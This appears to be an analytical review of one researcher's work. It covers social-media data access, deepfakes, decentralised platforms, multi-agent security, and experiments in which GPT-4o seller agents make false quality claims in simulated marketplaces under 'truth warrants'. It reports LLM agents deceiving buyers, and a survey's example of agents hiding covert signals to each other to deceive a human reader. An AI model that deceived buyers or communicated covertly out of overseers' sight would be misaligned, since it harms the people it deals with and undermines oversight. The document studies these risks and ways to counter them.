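Mehta's main argument about governance is based on the same loss of data that cut short Parrot Report. Researchers used to collect posts in bulk through platforms' application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program request data from another, but X and Reddit have since restricted theirs. Mehta told Wikimedia Enterprise that this "API apocalypse" was a turning point. He argued that users create the data that platforms sell advertising against, yet "we don't have programmatic access to that same data".

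In his slides, Mehta adds the premise that platforms will not change enough when change conflicts with their business interests. He also objects that Meta and Twitter reported on influence operations only afterwards, so outsiders could neither respond in time nor measure the harm. Meta published its reports quarterly in 2024 but now lists them as half-yearly, with the latest in March 2026.

Mehta's remedies are mostly ways to work around the platforms. He proposes that researchers build external tools, sample large networks instead of collecting them whole, record the full activity of suspicious accounts, and use local and global news to crowdsource audits. Arbiter is his attempt at such a tool, and he has given several recent talks about it, including one at NYU in March 2026. But Arbiter still depends on the platforms' permission. YouTube and Bluesky supply data to SimPPL, and a company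 that grants access can withdraw it, as Twitter did. Mehta's premises therefore support a stronger conclusion than the one in his slides, which is that outside researchers need a right of access that a platform can't revoke when it dislikes the findings.

The strongest argument against open access is privacy. People who post in public have not necessarily agreed to let strangers map their associates, and a method that finds covert propagandists also finds dissidents organising a protest. This is a practical concern because Arbiter's users include a national regulator. Limiting access to vetted researchers, and setting rules on what they may publish about individuals, would preserve most of the benefit of open access.

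Mehta has also co-written several pieces on transparency. Three were for the Integrity Institute in 2023: a blog post on generative AI, a presentation on good practice in transparency, and a response to Meta's Oversight Board about keyword-based enforcement. Another, a paper on the history of transparency regulations, was presented at a digital government conference in Taiwan in 2024.

### Deepfakes and elections

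A single convincing fabricated video can do harm without any network behind it. Ranka, Surana and colleagues (2024) review this threat for lawmakers and civil society in *Examining the Implications of Deepfakes for Election Integrity*. All ten authors were at SimPPL, seven of them share first authorship, and Mehta is last. They start from the premise that AI has made disinformation cheaper to produce at scale. A deepfake, a realistic fake made with AI, can make a candidate appear to say things they never said or mislead voters about how to vote. They note that both leading candidates in Argentina's 2023 election used fabricated images and videos against each other.

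Ranka and colleagues doubt that detection software can solve the problem. It is slow, it does worse on low-quality video, and its developers usually train it on cleaner footage than people share online. Platforms' rules also differed at the time. For example, YouTube was planning to make creators disclose realistic synthetic content, while X banned deceptive media but generally exempted satire. The researchers recommend ways to authenticate genuine content, compulsory labels on AI-altered media, public education, and legal penalties for malicious use.

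The paper shows that deepfakes were used, but it does not measure whether they changed any votes. Meta's investigators reported in May 2024 that they had not seen realistic AI-generated media of politicians become a broader trend among the covert networks they tracked. Global Voices reported less online political disinformation around Bangladesh's 2024 election than experts had predicted, possibly because the main opposition parties boycotted the vote. Both observations are more than two years old, and generation tools have improved greatly since.

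Of the four measures, compulsory labels are the easiest to evade, since a forger can leave the label off. Authentication is more robust because it doesn't depend on the forger's cooperation. A broadcaster or campaign can certify its own recordings, and viewers can treat an uncertified clip with suspicion. This works only if certification becomes common enough that its absence suggests a clip may be forged.

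### Decentralised platforms

Another way to address the data problem is to use a network that no single company controls. In the Bluesky study, Surve and colleagues, with Mehta as last author, call the large platforms "walled gardens". These platforms keep users' data and contacts inside, rank posts by undisclosed rules, and design their menus to steer people into sharing more. Leaving is hard because users can't take much with them.

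Bluesky's design addresses each complaint by letting users move their data to another host without losing their identity, and choose who moderates and ranks what they see. The study presents this as a promising alternative, but it does not compare Bluesky's users with those of centralised platforms, so it cannot show that Bluesky gives users more control in practice.

Power can also concentrate again in decentralised networks. *Navigating Decentralized Online Social Networks* (2025) gives the example of Mastodon, a network of independently run servers, where activity gathered on one server, mastodon.social, after Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. The review also warns that these networks can shelter content that other platforms have removed.

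Almost all of Bluesky's data, including its record of blocks, is open to researchers. This openness has some downsides for users, since a harasser can also look up which of their targets have blocked them.

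## Security among interacting AI agents and the truth-warrant experiments

People control the accounts in the campaigns that Arbiter traces, even when software does the posting, but an LLM agent can deceive someone without any person telling it to. Mehta has studied this mainly in simulated shops, where he and his co-authors ask whether a financial penalty keeps sellers more honest than customer ratings do.

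### The 2023 workshop on multi-agent security

Researchers introduced multi-agent security as a named field, covering both threats and defences, at a workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in New Orleans on 16 December 2023. The programme, *Multi-Agent Security*, lists the organisers as Christian Schroeder de Witt, Hawra Milani, Klaudia Krawiecka, Mehta, Carla Cremer and Martin Strohmeier.

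Mehta posted the call for papers, *Multi-Agent Security Workshop* (2023), but the whole committee signed it. The organisers called security "the foundation of cooperation among AI agents, humans, institutions, and nations". Their definition of "multi-agent systems" included people, institutions and the platforms connecting them as well as AI programs, so a shop with AI sellers and human buyers would count.

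At the workshop, Hammond (2023) argued in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that advanced agents would soon interact in high-stakes settings, that these interactions pose different kinds of risk than a single agent does, and that too few people were working on those risks. Gleave reported in *Multi-Agent Vulnerabilities in Superhuman AI* that several Go programs stronger than any human are vulnerable to a simple adversarial strategy.

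Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues survey the field in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025, revised 2026), which Mehta did not co-author. They argue that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system. For example, two agents might coordinate to deceive a human reader by hiding signals to each other in harmless-looking messages on a shared board. The survey is mostly a research agenda, and many of the threats it covers were not yet widely observed at the time of writing. Mehta's experiments test one threat, a seller who lies about quality, and one defence.

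### How a truth warrant works

The seller can lie because of information asymmetry, which means that one side of a deal knows something the other can't verify. An online buyer who sees only a photograph, for example, can't check whether a bag is real leather. If buyers can't tell good products from bad, they won't pay the price of a good one, and honest sellers may leave the market.

Online shops mostly rely on ratings to solve this problem. But a bad rating comes after someone has lost money, and a seller can buy fake reviews or start again under a new name. Ratings also have less effect on a seller who plans to quit. Lei and colleagues cite research on eBay that found negative feedback rose by 44% before sellers left.

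A truth warrant adds a penalty for each false claim by holding the seller's money, called the stake, in escrow. A buyer pays a small fee to challenge the claim and wins the stake if the challenge succeeds. Marshall Van Alstyne, an economist at Boston University, proposed the idea for false news before Mehta worked on it. Boston University's *CDS Faculty Awarded NSF Grant* lists a six-person team, without Mehta, for a $550,000 project on the subject. *Truth Bounties* (Arbel and Gilbert, 2024) sets out a similar scheme for publishers. Mehta's main contribution is to test warrants in marketplaces.

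How large should the stake be? Let *s* be the selling price, *c* the cost of making the low-quality good, *w* the stake, and *p* the chance that a false claim meets a successful challenge. A seller who passes off a low-quality good as a high-quality one, with a warrant, earns on average:

s − c − pw

This is negative, so that lying loses money, when:

w > (s − c) / p

If every lie is successfully challenged, *p* is 1 and the stake only has to exceed the profit from the lie. If half are, the stake has to exceed twice that profit.

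Mehta, Aaron Nichols, Nina Mazar and Van Alstyne derive the version with *p* in a draft working paper, *Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025). They then test warrants in an experiment with these payoffs:

| Seller's choice | Price | Production cost | Stake lost | Profit if the good sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High quality, no warrant | 10 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
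| High quality, warrant | 12 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Low quality sold as high, warrant, successful challenge | 12 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Low quality sold as high, no warrant | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8 |

The draft's own condition requires a stake above 10, but the stake is only 8, so a seller who loses the challenge still makes a profit of 2. A stake below 10 can still make honesty the better choice. It only has to exceed 4/*p*, where 4 is what a seller saves by making the cheaper good and *p* is the share of false claims that are successfully challenged. A stake of 8 is therefore enough if *p* is more than half.

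The last row of the table shows a bigger problem. Warrants are voluntary, and the most profitable sale is a lie without one, so the scheme works only if buyers avoid unwarranted goods. A seller who can't sell a low-quality good loses the 2 it cost to make. If honest warranted goods always sell, lying without a warrant is more profitable only when the good sells more than 80% of the time.

### Human buyers and scripted sellers

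The researchers recruited 250 people in the United States and randomly assigned half to a market with ratings only and half to one with ratings and warrants. Each person played up to seven rounds as a buyer. In each round, they saw seven products, all advertised as high quality, and could buy up to three.

The sellers were seven simple programs. One was always honest and always offered a warrant, and another always cheated. A third, the "politician", sold good products for two rounds, switched to bad ones until it made a sale, and then became honest again. Sellers could change their brand name for free to escape bad ratings. The draft's headline figure of 5,208 rounds counts each seller program's rounds separately across 124 valid games, so these are not 5,208 independent tests. The regressions use 10,578 observations, and the draft does not explain how this number relates to the 5,208 rounds.

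Warranted products sold 0.31 more units per round than unwarranted ones in the same market, while each point of net rating added 0.16 units. Mehta and his co-authors conclude that warrants are worth nearly twice as much as ratings, but they are comparing a yes-or-no label with one step on a scale whose unit they do not define.

By the same regression, and setting ratings aside, warranted products sold about 0.12 units more than products in the ratings-only market, and unwarranted ones sold about 0.19 units fewer. Over half of the 0.31-unit gap between them therefore comes from buyers avoiding products without the label, which the scheme depends on. At the resulting sales rate, an unwarranted lie brings in about 1.9 per round against a production cost of 2, so it is no longer profitable. An honest warranted product also makes a small loss, bringing in 5.9 against a cost of 6, because a single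 buyer cannot absorb the stock of seven sellers.

Four features of the design limit what follows from these results:

- **Who offered warrants.** The researchers randomly assigned buyers to markets, but the sellers' scripts determined which products had warrants. The honest program always offered one, so the 0.31 may partly reflect buyers learning which seller to trust.
- **Disputes.** The draft proposes a jury of other users, but the experiment used a perfect judge that always knew the product's true quality.
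- **Prices.** Warranted products cost 20% more, while buyers' budgets stayed the same. Sales were 11.4% lower in the warrant market and buyers were worse off. Some also lost money by challenging true claims.
- **Seller behaviour.** The draft reports fewer false claims in the warrant market, but a note beside that result says it still "needs statistical testing".

The last of these matters most for the argument that warrants deter lying, because scripted sellers cannot weigh up a penalty. One of the seven cheats until its first sale and is honest afterwards, so anything that helps it sell sooner will reduce false claims. The experiment is good evidence that people value a warrant enough to pay for it, but it can't show that a warrant makes a seller more honest.

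### Language models as sellers

*Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI*, a conference paper by Mehta and colleagues, addresses that gap. According to Boston University's *research papers*, it studied people buying from advertisements that LLM agents wrote. Misleading advertising increased, but warrants then reduced it and raised honest sellers' profits.

It is unclear whether this study uses new data. The abstract gives 250 participants and about 5,000 rounds, nearly the same as in the draft. But a reanalysis of the draft's games could not show deception by language models, because the sellers in those games were scripted. The researchers may have run a second experiment of the same size, or they may have used language models for only part of the first. Until they clarify this, it is safer not to treat the two papers as independent confirmation of each other.

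Lei and colleagues replaced the human buyers as well. Their simulated market, TruthMarketTwin, has ten GPT-4o sellers and ten GPT-4o buyers trading for ten rounds. A high-quality good sells for $8 and costs $4 to make, while a low-quality one costs $2, so a seller earns $4 by selling a high-quality good honestly and $6 by passing off a low-quality one as high-quality. The $8 stake satisfies the stricter condition if every lie is successfully challenged. For a warranted product, honesty is the better choice as long as more than a quarter of lies are successfully challenged.

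They also tested the market under stress by giving sellers a notice about higher platform fees, a price war or a loan payment due in a week, and letting them message one another. These are the averages over five runs per condition:

| Notice to sellers | False sales, ratings only | False sales, with warrants | Buyer benefit, ratings only | Buyer benefit, with warrants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 14.0 | 776 | 1,485 |
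| Higher fees | 7.4 | 0.0 | 1,432 | 1,584 |
| Price war | 9.8 | 8.0 | 1,351 | 1,450 |
| Loan payment due | 9.6 | 1.0 | 1,447 | 1,565 |

Without a notice, warrants cut false sales by more than two-thirds and nearly doubled the benefit to buyers. Sellers' profits also rose, from $1,234 to $1,625. In the price war, warrants made almost no difference to false sales. Lei and colleagues attribute this to thinner profit margins, but the simulation fixed all prices, so margins didn't change. The "price war" was only a message that competitors had cut their prices. The result therefore shows that GPT-4o is sensitive to the messages it is given, but doesn't show how well warrants would work in a real price war.

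Lei and colleagues wrote the stress notices to create a temptation to lie, but adding a notice and a chat channel to the ratings-only market cut false sales from 45.8 to below 10, a larger reduction than adding warrants produced. The ratings-only baseline is also unstable. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers report about 132 false listings per run for that market, and they do not explain the gap.

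The ratings-only market was also an easier comparison for warrants than a real market with ratings would be. Buyers had enough money to buy everything on offer, and they did, so no seller lost a sale because of a bad rating.

According to the published totals, sellers in the market with warrants and no notice earned $84 from 14 false sales, exactly $6 each, which is the profit on an unpunished lie. The buyers' total also matches what they would have received if nobody had made a challenge. Sellers may have lied only about unwarranted goods, buyers may never have made a challenge, or the tables may leave out the penalties. In either of the first two cases, sellers became more honest because their instructions described a penalty, without anyone having to enforce it.

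Lei and colleagues also conclude that warrants change how agents reason. In the warrant market, sellers wrote more about quality and truthful marketing and less about repairing their reputations. But those sellers' instructions also explained warrants and the cost of lying, so some change in vocabulary was to be expected. Likewise, the finding that every seller would cheat in a final round comes from a hypothetical question that gave higher profit as the reason to cheat.

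### Would newer models behave the same way?

Lei and colleagues tested only GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Liu and colleagues showed in a simulated social network that changing the model can change whether a policy appears to work.

More capable sellers could change the result in either direction. In a market where everything sells, the most profitable strategy is to lie every time and never offer a warrant. GPT-4o lied in only about 13% of sales in the ratings-only market. A model that maximized profit more consistently would lie more, and warrants would not prevent it.

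More capable buyers would change that calculation. Lei and colleagues show that if buyers refuse any high-quality claim without a warrant and challenge every false claim that has one, unwarranted lies don't sell and warranted lies lose $2 each. Honest sellers then offer warrants, which cost them nothing, and dishonest sellers gain nothing by copying them, so warrants separate the two groups. This is a better argument for warrants than the simulation's averages, but it depends on buyers being that careful. The obvious next experiment would use newer models as both buyers and sellers and limit buyers' budgets, so that sellers had to compete for sales.

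### When a false claim has a warrant

Harper and Bambauer (2026) point out in *100% Guaranteed (Not a Guarantee)* that a warrant may also make a lie more credible until someone challenges it.

The best evidence on this comes from news headlines. *Truth warrants* (Nichols, 2025) reports three experiments with 5,277 participants, and Mehta wrote a related paper, now under review, with six others. In the first experiment, people earned five cents for sharing an interesting headline and lost five cents for sharing a boring one, whether or not it was true. Some could also warrant a headline, gaining ten cents if it was true and losing ten if it was false. People with this option shared true headlines 24 percentage points more often than people without it, and false ones 8 percentage points less often.

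The second experiment asked readers to rate the accuracy of headlines on a seven-point scale. A warrant with money behind it raised ratings by 0.36 points for true headlines, but also by 0.29 for false ones. This supports Harper and Bambauer's concern.

In the third experiment, participants did the sharing task before they rated any headlines, and some had used warrants themselves. For that group, a warrant still made true headlines more believable, by 0.29 points, but had no detectable effect on false ones. Experience with the system may teach people how far to trust it. However, the experiment also used some new headlines, so experience may not explain the whole difference. On a real platform, many readers would never have offered a warrant.

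A second reply is that people are selective about which claims they warrant. In the first experiment, true headlines were 19 percentage points more likely than false ones to get a warrant. Readers would therefore see more warranted truths than warranted lies, unless a propagandist treated the lost stake as a small advertising expense. Compensation also works better for purchases than in politics, because a cheated buyer can recover the money but a voter who believed a false rumour on election day can't vote again.

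### Claims that are hard to check

Claims in all these experiments were easy to check. The marketplaces recorded each product's quality, and Nichols used headlines that fact-checkers or established news outlets had already covered. Many important claims, such as that a supplement improves memory or that a factory treats its workers well, can't be checked so easily. Few buyers could prove those claims false, so *p* would be low.

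The stake then has to grow. With the prices from the 2025 experiment, if one false claim in ten meets a successful challenge, the stake must exceed 100 on a product that sells for 12. Honest sellers would have to tie up that money too. If judges wrongly took the stake in 2% of honest sales, those sellers would lose an average of 2 per sale, a third of their profit.

AI agents might help with part of this. Shahidi and colleagues expect them to make contracts cheaper to enforce, and a shopping agent that filed challenges automatically would raise *p* for products whose faults are easy to document. It could also flood the system with weak complaints. Arbel and Gilbert suggest a challenge fee of a few per cent of the stake, enough to discourage weak complaints without blocking good ones. But a fee can't make up for missing evidence, and Nichols leaves open who should decide disputed claims. The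 Boston University project proposes randomly chosen juries, which none of these experiments tested.
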